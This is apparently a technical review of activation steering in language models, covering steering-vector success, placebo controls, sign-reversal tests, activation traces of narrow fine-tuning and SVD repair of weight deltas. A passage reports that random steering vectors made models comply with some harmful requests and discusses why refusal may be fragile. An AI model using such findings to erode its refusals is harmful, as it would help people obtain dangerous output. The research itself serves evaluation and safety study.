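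In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that a trained classifier could identify a concept from the activations with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer of a model, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Billa argues that a steering vector works only if the model's last step, which converts the residual stream into logits, turns the vector into a higher score for the right token. To measure this, Billa applied that last step to the activations of earlier layers, a technique known as the *logit lens*, and counted how often the right token already had the highest score.

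Billa tested this in five models on 24 concepts, each with two classes of answer. A concept's highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. The choice of layer mattered greatly. In Gemma-2-2B, adding a vector for Paris at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, but a vector built the same way had no effect at the middle layer, where people often steer.

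These correlations are partly inflated, because a concept that never reaches the output scores zero on both measures. Without such concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stayed at 0.84 or above in three others. It also depended on the concepts being comparable, and was 0.18 and not significant in a more varied set with different numbers of possible answers. There were also individual failures, such as the gender vector, which had little room to raise the probability of "she" because it was already about 0.4 before steering.

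| Forecast | What it measures | What it should predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional agreement (Braun) | Mean cosine between training differences and the vector | Average effect and share of anti-steerable samples, 36 datasets | Significant for both |
| Discriminability, d′ (Braun) | Separation along the vector, relative to spread | The same | Significant for both |
| Raw separation (Bas and Novak) | Distance between the two averages | Trait score of steered answers, 50 behaviors | No relationship |
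| Logit-lens accuracy (Billa) | How often an earlier layer already gives the right token | Largest rise in the target token's probability, 24 concepts | Rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91 |

Only Braun's measures have been compared with the share of prompts on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. Billa's forecast concerns average effects on single-token answers, so the engineers can use it to predict whether and where a vector will have an effect, but not for how many users it will backfire.

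### One direction measured badly, or several directions

Low agreement among training pairs has two possible explanations. There may be one true direction for caution that each pair measures with a lot of noise. Or different prompts may need different directions, in which case no single vector can suit them all. Braun calls the resulting error *estimation error* in the first case and *approximation error* in the second.

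The size of the estimation error is easy to work out. Suppose every difference is the true direction plus independent noise, and a typical difference is R times as long as the true direction. The vector averaged from n pairs then has a cosine with the truth of about

1 / √(1 + (R² − 1)/n)

For R = 4, roughly the figure for datasets that are hard to steer, this gives 0.63 with ten pairs and 0.97 with 250. Braun's measurements agree with it fairly well. In most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. In the experiments where steering had the opposite of its intended effect on 29 to 43 percent of questions, the vectors were therefore already close to what unlimited pairs of the same kind would have produced, so estimation noise can't be the main reason for so many failures.

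A stable vector may still be wrong. When Braun and colleagues drew several hundred new pairs in the same format, the new vector had a cosine above 0.99 with the old one. Between the seven formats, however, the cosines for the same trait ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Each format evidently adds its own component to the vector, and collecting more pairs does not remove it, just as a biased judge stays biased however many answers it scores. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* reports a result that supports this. For six of seven behaviors, the most accurate vector was one built for a different behavior, which is roughly what one would expect if all the vectors worked about equally well.

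So there could still be one true direction hidden under the effects of format. The evidence for several directions comes from studies of how the differences vary. Robertson and colleagues collected differences for 100 questions, each with five pairs of contrasting instructions. Averaging can remove variation among the five pairs for the same question, but it can't help when the pairs give consistent directions for each question and those directions change from one question to the next. They call this change across questions *granularity*, and found that concepts with more of it were harder to steer, even after a search for the best layer and dose (r = −0.46).

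That correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in success, and Robertson and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion. They argue that a useful single direction often exists and that researchers miss it by using the same layer and dose for every concept. Tan and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They repeated the search over layers for their worst datasets, and the best layer was nearly always the one they had used. The two positions also conflict less than they seem to, because Robertson and colleagues give each vector a single overall score, and a vector can score well while moving a minority of prompts the wrong way.

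*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that activations lie on a curved surface, so the right steering direction depends on where a prompt's activations start. Many of the paper's estimated distances along the surface are much longer than the straight line between the same points. A method that follows the curve also steered two small models better than a straight-line method did. The distances are weaker evidence than the steering results because the estimate deliberately lengthens paths through regions with little data, which could make a flat surface look curved.

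Together, the findings are better explained by several directions, or by one direction mixed with format effects, than by simple noise, but they don't show how much each contributes. Braun's results are correlations from a single model, and most of the input-by-input tests use multiple-choice questions, where the answer letters alone can produce two clusters.

### What more data would do

If the problem is noise around one direction, more pairs will help. The error in the vector shrinks with the square root of their number, and the share of anti-steerable samples should keep falling. The engineers could also use larger doses. The dose multiplies the error along with the useful part, so with four times as many pairs they could double the dose before the error did as much damage. Bas and Novak saw something like this with a vegan persona. With few examples the trait peaked at a low dose, while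 with more examples it kept growing at higher doses and text quality held up better.

If there are several directions, more pairs of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of their average. In the caution example, the average would still be (1.4, 0.96) after a million pairs, and answers about leases would still become less cautious. Changing the mixture of pairs would help some prompts and hurt others. If the format of the questions causes the problem, the engineers need pairs in more formats, so that the formats' contributions partly cancel.

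They can tell which case they are in by building vectors from 50, 100, 200 and 400 pairs and plotting the share of test prompts that each vector shifts in the wrong direction. If the curve flattens well above zero, they should sort the failures by topic and by answer letter. A group that fails together, such as the lease prompts, could have its own vector. *IDEEA* (2026) automates this by grouping the training activations and choosing a direction for each input, such as the nearest group's. More data then helps again, because each group needs enough pairs for a stable average. With 250 pairs split 60 to 40, the engineers would have 150 for medicines and 100 for leases.

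## Placebo interventions: random, shuffled and dose-matched vectors

A caution vector may make a model's answers more careful because of its content, or because almost any change to the activations would. It is reasonable to doubt that the content is responsible, since some of the vectors that Braun and colleagues tested moved nearly as many questions the wrong way as the right way. To check, researchers use a *placebo control*, an intervention that matches the real one in size or procedure but lacks its intended content, though it is difficult to choose what to match.

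### What each control rules out

The simplest placebo is a random vector as long as the caution vector. To make one, the engineers draw a number from a bell curve for each number in the activation, often 4,096 of them, and rescale the result to the right length. They then add it at the same layer and dose. If the answers become just as careful, the effect comes from the size of the added vector rather than its direction.

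A random vector differs from the caution vector in more than content, though. The caution vector is an average of differences between real activations, so it points in a direction along which the model's activations vary, and the model may respond more strongly to any such direction. A vector from shuffled labels keeps this property. For each training pair, the engineers toss a coin. On heads they subtract the careless activation from the careful one as usual, and on tails they do the reverse. They then average the results and rescale. The texts and the procedure are the same, but the "careful" side no longer differs systematically from the other. If this vector works equally well, the extraction procedure is responsible for the effect.

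Two vectors of equal length can also disrupt a model to very different degrees, and a slightly confused model might hedge more and so seem cautious. To check for this, the engineers collect prompts that have nothing to do with caution and measure how much the caution vector changes the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then adjust the length of a random vector until it causes the same divergence. For small vectors, the divergence grows with the square of the length, so a random vector that causes a quarter of the divergence at the same length has to be made about twice as long. If this longer vector works as well as the caution vector, general disruption is enough to explain the result.

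### 109 settings and 20 draws of each control

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested all three controls against steering vectors for seven behaviors, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behavior, Raj chose a layer and then the most effective dose that kept losses on three general tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj kept the resulting 109 distinct settings fixed for the final test and drew 20 vectors of each control type at each setting. The disruption-matched vectors used 48 prompts, eight from each of the six other behaviors, and their divergence had to be within 10 percent of the real vector's.

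The measure was the probability the model assigned to whichever of two answers showed the behavior. The real vectors moved this probability in the intended direction by an average of 12.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 10.5 to 14.4), while the controls produced almost no gain.

| Control | Average gain, range over the four models | Settings where the real vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
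|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | −0.001 to 0.004 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | −0.011 to 0.009 | 72% |
| Random, equal disruption | 0.000 to 0.014 | 84% |

With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two largest values. If the real vector were another draw from the controls, it would be the largest of the 21 with probability 1/21, or 4.8 percent, so no single setting can give much stronger evidence than that, however well its vector works. Each setting would need about 2,200 draws to pass a correction for 109 tests. Raj therefore treats these percentages as descriptive. The overall conclusion still holds, because chance alone would put the last column between 5 and 10 percent.

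The real vector beat the shuffled vectors less often than it beat the other placebos, especially in Llama 3.1, where it did so in only 53 percent of settings. A shuffled vector keeps some of the real one, with a random sign, because the coin tosses used for shuffling rarely balance exactly. That remainder is tiny at first, but so is everything else left in the average, and the rescaling enlarges both. The strong results of the shuffled vectors therefore don't necessarily mean that the extraction procedure causes much of the effect.

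If a typical training difference is R times as long as the real vector, a shuffled vector's cosine with the real one is typically about 1/R, regardless of the number of pairs. In Braun's measurements, R is about 2 for behaviors that are easy to steer and 4 for hard ones, so the cosines are about 0.5 and 0.25. A random vector with 4,096 numbers has a typical cosine of only 0.016. The closest of 20 shuffled vectors would have a cosine of about 0.7 for the easy behaviors and 0.4 for the hard ones, enough to reproduce a good part of the real effect. Shuffled vectors are therefore a sound control for averages, where the random signs cancel, but a very strict one when each draw is compared with the real vector.

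### Equal length and equal dose

Matching vectors by length is an inexact control because vectors of the same length can affect an activation differently. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, point out that adding a vector can change both the direction and the length of an activation. For example, adding (5, 0) to the activation (10, 0) increases its length to 15 without turning it, while adding (0, 5) turns it by 27 degrees and increases its length only to 11.2. A random vector is nearly always almost perpendicular to the activation, so it acts like (0, 5). A real steering vector may be partly aligned with the activations, or opposed to them, and so turn them by a different amount.

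The turn matters more for the behavior than the change in length. In seven models, Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to recognize concepts such as sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only the direction of each activation did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the length were nearly useless. Length did affect fluency, however. When activations were turned strongly toward a concept, letting them also grow by up to 20 percent lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of up to 1.8. An equal-length placebo could therefore differ from the real vector in how far it turns the activations and how much it harms fluency, apart from any difference in content. Reporting the average turn for both vectors would show how well they match.

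The same steering multiplier can also be a different dose in another model. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that one raw multiplier moved activations by 12 to 27 percent of their length, depending on the size of the Qwen3 model. Larger models seemed easier to steer when the study used raw doses, one fixed layer and a simple measure of success, but the trend disappeared when any one of these choices was corrected. A placebo that matches the real vector in one model therefore has to be rebuilt for the next.

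### Placebos with the wrong content

Beating a random vector is a fairly easy test. A harder one uses a vector for a different concept, such as a formality vector in place of the caution vector.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran such a test on English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and on changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model. Their prompts contained worked examples with the answers mixed up, so the models could no longer infer the task from them. The steering vector came from prompts with correct examples and was meant to restore the task. A score of 1 means that steering shifted the model toward the right answer as much as copying in the activations from a correct prompt at the steered layer and all later ones.

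In Llama, the task vector scored 0.824, and four other vectors of equal length scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the task vector scored 0.544, well above a random vector's 0.175 but below three vectors built from real activations, which scored between 0.612 and 0.665. Two of these three came from the difference between correct and mixed-up prompts for the same task, so their high scores are not evidence that a vector's content is irrelevant. The third was for a different task, yet it promoted the past tense at least as well as the intended vector.

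These doses were extreme, with a vector 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural length, neither vector had much effect (0.007 and 0.017). Shih and colleagues also tested only one task and one layer per model, on 64 prompts each. The Qwen result is more a reason for caution about very large doses than a finding about Qwen models in general.

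Raj made a similar comparison with weaker steering, by steering one behavior and measuring the six others. With each steering vector scaled to 20 percent of the activation's usual length, the average absolute change in another behavior never exceeded about 0.036 and was between 0.006 and 0.016 at most depths. The cosine between two behaviors' vectors weakly predicted the direction of the change (rank correlation 0.29) but barely predicted its size.

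A vector can pass all of these tests and still have the wrong content if the training pairs mixed it with the right content. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, used questions about whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. When they built their vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector that stands for "expected" should now favor whichever letter has that meaning, while one that stands for the letter C should keep favoring C.

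With the original letters, the vectors moved the score toward the intended answer by 4.63, after subtracting the average effect of five random vectors. When the letters were assigned to the answers in five other ways, the shift toward the intended answer averaged only 0.29, ranging from −0.97 to 2.18, while the shift toward the old letter stayed between 3.00 and 4.13. So the shift toward the intended answer depended on how the answers were labeled, and it sometimes vanished or reversed.

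Random vectors can't expose this problem, because the effect is specific to the vector. Shuffled labels can't either, because shuffling removes both the letter and the meaning. The control that works is to keep the vector and change the questions. Gao and colleagues also found a likely source of the letter effect. They had recorded the activations just before the answer, after the model had processed the list of options. When they recorded them at the end of the scenario instead, before the options appeared, the letter effect shrank by 98 percent.

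However, the Qwen model's answers followed the meaning more than the letter in a larger test that also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with digits. On a dataset of judgments about everyday actions, the meaning had more influence under all five reassignments. As in Tan and colleagues' experiments, the influence of the answer letters differs between datasets, so the company would have to check its own data.

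### Reversing the sign

Some effects don't depend on the direction of the push, and the controls' near-zero averages are only weak evidence against them. A random vector is as likely as its opposite, so any effect that reverses with the sign cancels over many draws. Only an effect shared by both signs could remain, and Raj's measure hides much of that too. If every push made refusal 5 points more likely, this would count as a gain of 5 where the aim was more refusal and a loss of 5 where the aim was less, and the two would cancel when averaged over both kinds of setting.

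The *sign-reversal test* looks for shared effects directly. The engineers measure the score three times: without steering, at a dose of +a and at a dose of −a. Then

directional part = (score at +a − score at −a) / 2

shared part = (score at +a + score at −a) / 2 − unsteered score

Suppose the company's model scores 70 on arithmetic without steering, 66 with the caution vector added and 60 with it subtracted. The directional part is (66 − 60)/2 = 3, and the shared part is (66 + 60)/2 − 70 = −7. This suggests that the caution direction raises the score by 3 points, and that steering this strongly with either sign lowers it by 7. An engineer who had only tried adding the vector would report that caution lowers the arithmetic score by 4 points.

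For small doses, the directional part grows roughly in proportion to the dose and the shared part with its square. At a fraction t of the original dose, the change in the score would be

3t − 7t²

The effect is −0.25 at half the full dose and +0.31 at a quarter. It is best at about a fifth of the full dose and harmful above 43 percent. A vector that looks harmful at full dose can therefore help slightly at a low dose. The formula may also explain why effects often rise and then fall as the dose increases, as Wu and colleagues observed when they steered models toward particular concepts.

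Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found low-dose gains of this kind in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, where some weak interventions improved measures they weren't meant to affect. Their test suite, SteerScope, compares 23 ways of changing a model's behavior on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the methods steer activations, and the rest use prompts or fine-tuning. When they reversed the vector, the gains vanished or turned into losses. If weak steering helped the model regardless of direction, both signs would have produced gains. They conclude that the concepts are entangled, so steering toward one also moves another.

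SteerScope also has a placebo, called Random, which splits the training examples into two groups at random and subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. Like coin-tossed pairs, this keeps the texts and the procedure but removes the concept. But two random groups have similar averages, so the vector tends to be short. A fair comparison has to rescale it, as Raj did with the shuffled vectors, because otherwise the placebo has a weaker dose.

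At higher doses, the intended effect and the side effects generally grew together. Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of fluency, ability and safety into an average loss, with each measure expressed as a share of its range. One of the strongest steering methods raised a concept's expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average loss of 12 percent. None of the activation methods had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also having larger side effects. This ranking weights the eleven measures equally, which a company worried mainly about safety might not want. The result is still a good reason to try telling the model to be careful before building a vector.

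We can't tell from the coupling alone whether the concept or the push causes the damage. Raj's results on free-form answers let us roughly separate the two. A judge model scored each of the four models' answers to 24 prompts per behavior on a scale from 0 to 4. The last two columns are calculated from the average scores.

| Behavior | Negative dose | Unsteered | Positive dose | Directional part | Shared part |
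|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy** | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | +0.71 | −0.23 |
| **Refusal** | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | +0.13 | −0.24 |
| **Hallucination** | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | +0.22 |

The sycophancy vector mostly had the intended effect. The hallucination vector made the models invent more whether Raj added or subtracted it, so it would have seemed to work if he had tested only the positive dose. The split between directional and shared effects is approximate, because the positive and negative doses were chosen separately and may differ in size, and small shared effects could be due to chance. But these vectors are among those that clearly beat all three placebos on two-option questions, so success on those questions doesn't guarantee a directional effect on the text users get.

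A shared part doesn't always indicate damage. Suppose a model gives a careful answer 90 percent of the time, and a vector moves the underlying logit by exactly 2 in either direction. The rate becomes 98.5 percent with the vector added and 54.9 percent with it subtracted. The formulas give a shared part of −13.3 points, but only because the rate can't exceed 100 percent. The shared part would be zero if computed from logits. It is also less precise than the directional part. If each of the three scores has an independent standard error of 2 points, the shared part has a standard error of 2.4 points and the directional part has one of 1.4.

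Wu and colleagues use a stricter, related test. They compare the vector for Paris with the vector for a rival concept, Tokyo, because subtracting a Paris vector may not correspond to anything meaningful. The Paris vector must make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo vector must do the opposite, and random vectors must do neither. They chose layers and doses using other concepts, and between 71 and 100 percent of the 24 concepts tested passed in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

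### When the placebo has an effect of its own

All these comparisons are easiest to interpret when a placebo does nothing, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Rogue Scalpel* that random vectors can have a consistent and unwelcome effect. They gave 100 harmful requests to several families of models and counted how often the models complied. Steering with random vectors raised the compliance rate from 0 percent to between 1 and 13 percent. Another model judged the answers and counted incoherent text as safe, so gibberish doesn't explain the increase.

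Those figures come from the revised version of February 2026. The first version, from September 2025, gave a higher range of 2 to 27 percent, partly because it used stronger doses. The revision used more moderate doses, chosen to leave the models' general abilities intact, so its lower range is the better guide to what someone might cause by accident.

This is consistent with random vectors having no average effect on a behavior. Random vectors may weaken a model's preference for refusing as often as they strengthen it. But when every request starts on the refusing side, only weakening that preference can change the answer, for the same reason that random noise lowered accuracy in the earlier two-option calculation. If the preference for refusing is 4 logits and random vectors shift it with a standard deviation of 2.5, about 5 percent of answers will change from refusal to compliance while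 the average preference stays the same. The rise in compliance is therefore a directional effect, even though different vectors affect different requests.

The rate starts at 0 percent, so it can only go up, but that doesn't explain why it rises as much as it does. The revised experiments don't establish that refusal is more fragile than general ability, even though refusal fell at doses that left ability intact, because the two measures aren't quite comparable. Accuracy can stay level while many answers change, since newly right answers can offset newly wrong ones. Refusal starts at 100 percent, so no new refusals can offset the ones that are lost. A fairer comparison would measure the share of right answers that the same random vectors turn wrong. If that share is also between 1 and 13 percent, refusal is no more fragile than general ability.

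If refusal does turn out to be especially fragile, there are several possible reasons. Developers usually train a model to refuse after it has learned to continue almost any text, so a disturbed model might go back to continuing whatever text it is given. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that refusal forms in layers where the model's decisions are still easy to alter. Refusal may also rely on a single signal, with no backup if that signal is disrupted. Raj cites a finding by Arditi and colleagues that changing activations along one direction changes whether a model refuses.

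A random vector is unlikely to work by directly opposing that signal, because with 4,096 numbers per activation, it typically has less than 2 percent of its length along any given direction. It could instead weaken the signal indirectly, because each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. A random vector is almost perpendicular to the activation, so adding one half as long as the activation makes the sum √(1 + 0.5²), or 1.12, times as long as the original. Rescaling then shrinks everything that was already in the stream to 89 percent of its former size, including any signal that a request is harmful. The loss is the same for a vector and its opposite, and for small doses it grows with the square of the dose, like the shared part in the sign-reversal test.

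Aparin and Gaintseva's later work on activation length is compatible with this idea. They hypothesize that forcing a concept into an activation of fixed length leaves less capacity for other information from the context. They didn't test refusal, though, and shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. Random vectors of the same length all cause almost the same shrinkage, yet most combinations of vector and request still ended in a refusal, so the particular disturbance each vector adds must determine which refusals fail.

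A placebo that changes the model's behavior has to be compared with the unsteered model as well as with the real vector. Suppose the company's model complies with 0 percent of harmful requests without steering, 6 percent with random vectors of equal length and 8 percent with the caution vector. The caution vector adds 8 points over the unsteered model, which is the increase people would encounter if the company released the steered model. An engineer who reported only the 2-point difference from the placebo would make the vector look nearly harmless.

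The 2 points measure what the vector's content contributes, and a better set of training pairs might remove them. The other 6 come from pushing on the activations at that dose, so the company would need a smaller dose or a different method to remove them. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar division when they steered with vectors for harmless concepts, taken from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognizable features. Those vectors raised compliance by 1 to 4 points more than random ones did, so in many cases most of the increase did not depend on the concept.

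## Looking inside fine-tuned models: average activation shifts and the spectrum of the weight delta

A placebo helps explain a change in behavior only after someone has noticed it. The company's engineers could also compare the insides of the base and fine-tuned models without deciding in advance which behavior to test. They can look for a consistent difference in the activations, or split the weight delta into large and small components and test which ones matter.

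### The average shift on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false advice about baking cakes. They ran each model and its unmodified counterpart on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they took the activations at the middle layer and averaged the difference over all the texts:

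average shift at position j = mean of (h_j after − h_j before)

Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the scatter across texts by a factor of about 100, leaving a shift common to nearly all of them. The team translated this shift into words using a technique called Patchscope, which inserts it at the end of a prompt made of repeated words and records which tokens the model predicts. For one model fine-tuned on text about cakes, the predicted tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". At the most informative position, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens fit the training topic, far more than for the average activations of the original or fine-tuned model alone.

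The shift also works as a steering vector. The team added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered 20 ordinary requests, using the greatest strength that kept the text coherent. When they asked a model fine-tuned on cake baking for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote what looked like the start of a manual on scientific baking. In general, the steered answers resembled the fine-tuning data much more than the unsteered ones did.

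People easily find meaning in a list of words when they already know the answer, so the team gave the task to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent received the tokens and the steered answers but no hint about the topic, and it could put five prompts to both models. Another language model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad topic. The agent scored at least 2 for 91 percent of the models and at least 4 for 30 percent. An agent that saw only ordinary answers, but could try 50 prompts, reached those scores for 39 percent and 1 percent of the models. The shift seems to reveal the topic more reliably than the details.

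This is a directional effect across texts, and mostly a side effect, since a model shouldn't lean toward cakes when the subject is something else. It might also explain the company's strangest result, in which one of the five fine-tuned models sent a vocabulary question to a physician. If the caution conversations were largely about medicines, all five models might have a constant shift toward medical topics that is too weak to alter most answers but strong enough to alter that one. The engineers could test this by computing each model's shift and checking whether all five are similar.

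### Replacing the shift

To find out what the shift does, Minder and colleagues removed it while the fine-tuned model ran, by replacing only the part of each activation along the shift with the corresponding part from the base model. For example, if the shift points along the first coordinate, and the activation is (2, 3) in the base model and (6, 4) in the fine-tuned one, the result is (2, 4).

This made three fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents. Two of them, a Qwen and a Llama model, became better at predicting ordinary web text. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse at this, about as much as when the team replaced its activations along unrelated directions. Those unrelated directions were differences between two of the base model's activations, because a purely random direction would have had almost no effect and been too easy a control.

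The team therefore interprets the shift as a form of overfitting. Every training document was about the same topic, so a model could lower its error by always shifting its activations toward that topic, and no document penalized this. But "overfitting" usually means learning quirks of particular examples, and this shift would presumably also help with new documents about cakes, so it is more like a wrong expectation about what people will ask.

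Consistent with this, adding ordinary text equal to a tenth of the 40,000 training documents greatly reduced the shift, and when the amounts were equal, the agent no longer averaged above 2 in any setting. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama, so weaker learning may explain part of the reduction. In the comments on an earlier forum post about the work, one of the researchers reported that the effect also appears with full fine-tuning, so LoRA isn't the cause.

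Averaging over texts, like averaging over prompts, can hide shifts in opposite directions. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, even though that training greatly changes the model's behavior. Finding no average shift is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed little.

### Splitting a weight delta into components

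Weights can be compared without running the model at all. The standard tool is the *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple components:

Δ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component measures how much of the input lies along one direction (v), multiplies that amount by a strength (s, the *singular value*), and produces an output along another direction (u). The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

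Suppose Δ has the rows (2, 2) and (1, −1). It maps the input (1, 1) to (4, 0), which is 2.83 times as long, and the input (1, −1) to (0, 2), which is 1.41 times as long. These two mappings are the components of Δ, and the factors 2.83 and 1.41 are their strengths. The squared strengths, 8 and 2, add up to the sum of the squared entries of Δ, called its *energy*, so the first component accounts for 80 percent of the energy.

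The decomposition is useful because noise can't make any one component very strong. If an m × n matrix contains only independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its largest singular value is close to

σ(√m + √n)

This is the *Marchenko–Pastur edge*, which is 0.128 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with σ = 0.001. A coordinated pattern that changes every entry by only 0.0001, up or down, is a tenth the size of the noise, so anyone looking at single weights would miss it. But its singular value is 4,096 × 0.0001, or about 0.41, more than three times the edge.

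### Where to cut

A component just above the edge may be real and still not be worth keeping, because noise distorts it. For a square matrix, measure strengths in units of σ√n, which puts the edge at 2. If a component has a true strength θ above 1, its measured strength is about θ + 1/θ. Its measured direction is also tilted: a formula given by Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, puts the squared cosine with the true direction at 1 − 1/θ². From these two facts we can work out the squared error of each choice:

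keep the component: 2 + 3/θ²

drop the component: θ²

The two are equal when θ² = 3, which corresponds to a measured strength of 4/√3 ≈ 2.309, the *Gavish–Donoho threshold*. The median singular value of pure noise is 0.808 in the same units, so the threshold is 2.309/0.808 ≈ 2.858 times the median.

A component with θ = 1.5 has a measured strength of 2.17, which is above the edge, but keeping it gives an error of 3.33, while dropping it gives only 2.25. A component with θ below 1 doesn't rise above the edge. Since noise components have an average squared strength of 1, a real component as strong as a typical noise component can't be seen in the list of singular values. A threshold that minimizes error in the matrix therefore doesn't guarantee that everything below it is noise.

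Nishikawa and colleagues warn that the threshold may let some noise through in matrices of limited size. This matters little for matrices with thousands of rows, where chance moves the edge by around a tenth of a percent and the threshold is 15 percent above it. They also caution that the weights of larger networks often have too many large singular values to fit the Marchenko–Pastur curve, which is a more serious concern.

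### DG-Hard, step by step

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, use this threshold to repair fine-tuned models. They treat the weight delta as a few strong components that carry the new task, plus a *bulk* of weak ones that training left behind by accident. Their method, DG-Hard, deletes the bulk. It needs only the two sets of weights and processes one matrix at a time:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get Δ.
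2. Compute the SVD of Δ. Suppose a 5 × 5 matrix has singular values of 12, 5, 2, 1.5 and 0.5.
3. Divide the shorter side of the matrix by the longer one. The ratio determines two constants, which are 0.808 and 2.309 for a square matrix.
4. Estimate the noise from the median singular value: σ = 2 / (0.808 × √5) = 1.107.
5. Calculate the threshold: 2.309 × 1.107 × √5 = 5.72, or 2.858 times the median.
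6. Set every singular value that isn't above 5.72 to zero. Only the 12 remains.
7. Rebuild the matrix from the remaining component, 12·u₁v₁ᵀ.
8. Add it to the base weights.

The edge here is 4.95, so the second component is slightly too strong for noise, but DG-Hard still deletes it. Five singular values are far too few for the theory, but the steps are the same for five thousand. The surviving component holds 82 percent of the energy. Real updates are much less concentrated. In one matrix from a Llama model, 30 of 3,072 components survived. In two fine-tuned models for which Abro and Tahir report the overall size, the surviving parts held about 10 and 3 percent of the energy.

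The main comparison is with *WiSE-FT*, an older method that averages the base and fine-tuned weights. An equal average halves every component, so the example's singular values would become 6, 2.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.25. Neither method needs data.

### What the repair recovered

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each, producing 14 models. They tested each model on nine benchmarks outside its training task, for 126 results. Compared with the base model, 30 results fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3.

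| | DG-Hard | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of the losses recovered (30 results)** | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| **Share of the gains kept (55 results)** | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| **Other results still less than 3 points below the base model (41 results)** | 85.4% | 90.2% |
| **Accuracy on the trained task, relative to the unrepaired model** | 97.3% | 97.5% |

A combined score, which penalizes a low value in any row, is 83.3 for DG-Hard and 76.4 for WiSE-FT. When Abro and Tahir scored each of the 14 models separately, DG-Hard was better on seven, WiSE-FT was better on four, and they tied on three. Nearly all of DG-Hard's wins were on Qwen models.

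The first row is close to a tie, given error margins of 4 to 5 points. DG-Hard did better on the 19 losses of less than 10 points, but on the 11 larger ones it recovered an average of 92 percent, compared with 96 percent for WiSE-FT. Some of the small losses are partly due to chance, because they were measured on only a few hundred questions. Selecting results because they fell makes almost any later change look like a recovery, just as selecting gains makes any change look like a loss. This bias affects both methods.

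DG-Hard and WiSE-FT differ clearly in how well they preserve the gains from fine-tuning. In a further comparison on two models, Abro and Tahir adjusted DG-Hard so that the remaining update was about half its original length, as with WiSE-FT. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Qwen model then scored 90.3 percent with DG-Hard and 91.1 with WiSE-FT, and a Llama model scored 72.8 and 71.1. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, fine-tuning had raised the same Qwen model's score from 50.6 to 87.3 percent. The score was 87.1 after DG-Hard and 60.9 after WiSE-FT. How much a model recovers therefore seems to depend mainly on how much of the update is removed, while the gains depend on which part remains. This is good evidence that the strong components carry much of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

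DG-Hard also moved safety behavior back toward the base model. Abro and Tahir measured this on six of the models. A Llama model trained on Winogrande, a set of questions about what pronouns refer to, refused 75.5 percent of harmful requests, down from 88.0, and the repair raised this to 84.0. A Qwen model trained to judge whether sentences answer a question refused 15.6 percent of harmless requests, up from 2.8, and the repair reduced this to 4.0. The repair sometimes overshot. It lowered the refusal rate of a Qwen model trained on medical questions from 99.5 percent to 91.5, below the base model's 95.0. Abro and Tahir report no safety results for WiSE-FT, so simply moving the weights toward the base model might have worked as well.

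### Whether the bulk is noise

The first reason for calling the bulk noise is its shape. In the Llama matrix with 30 surviving components, the discarded singular values match the Marchenko–Pastur curve with a score of 94 out of 100, meaning that the largest gap between the two cumulative curves is 6 points. For a random matrix of that size, the gap would be a small fraction of a point, so the bulk resembles noise but clearly isn't pure noise.

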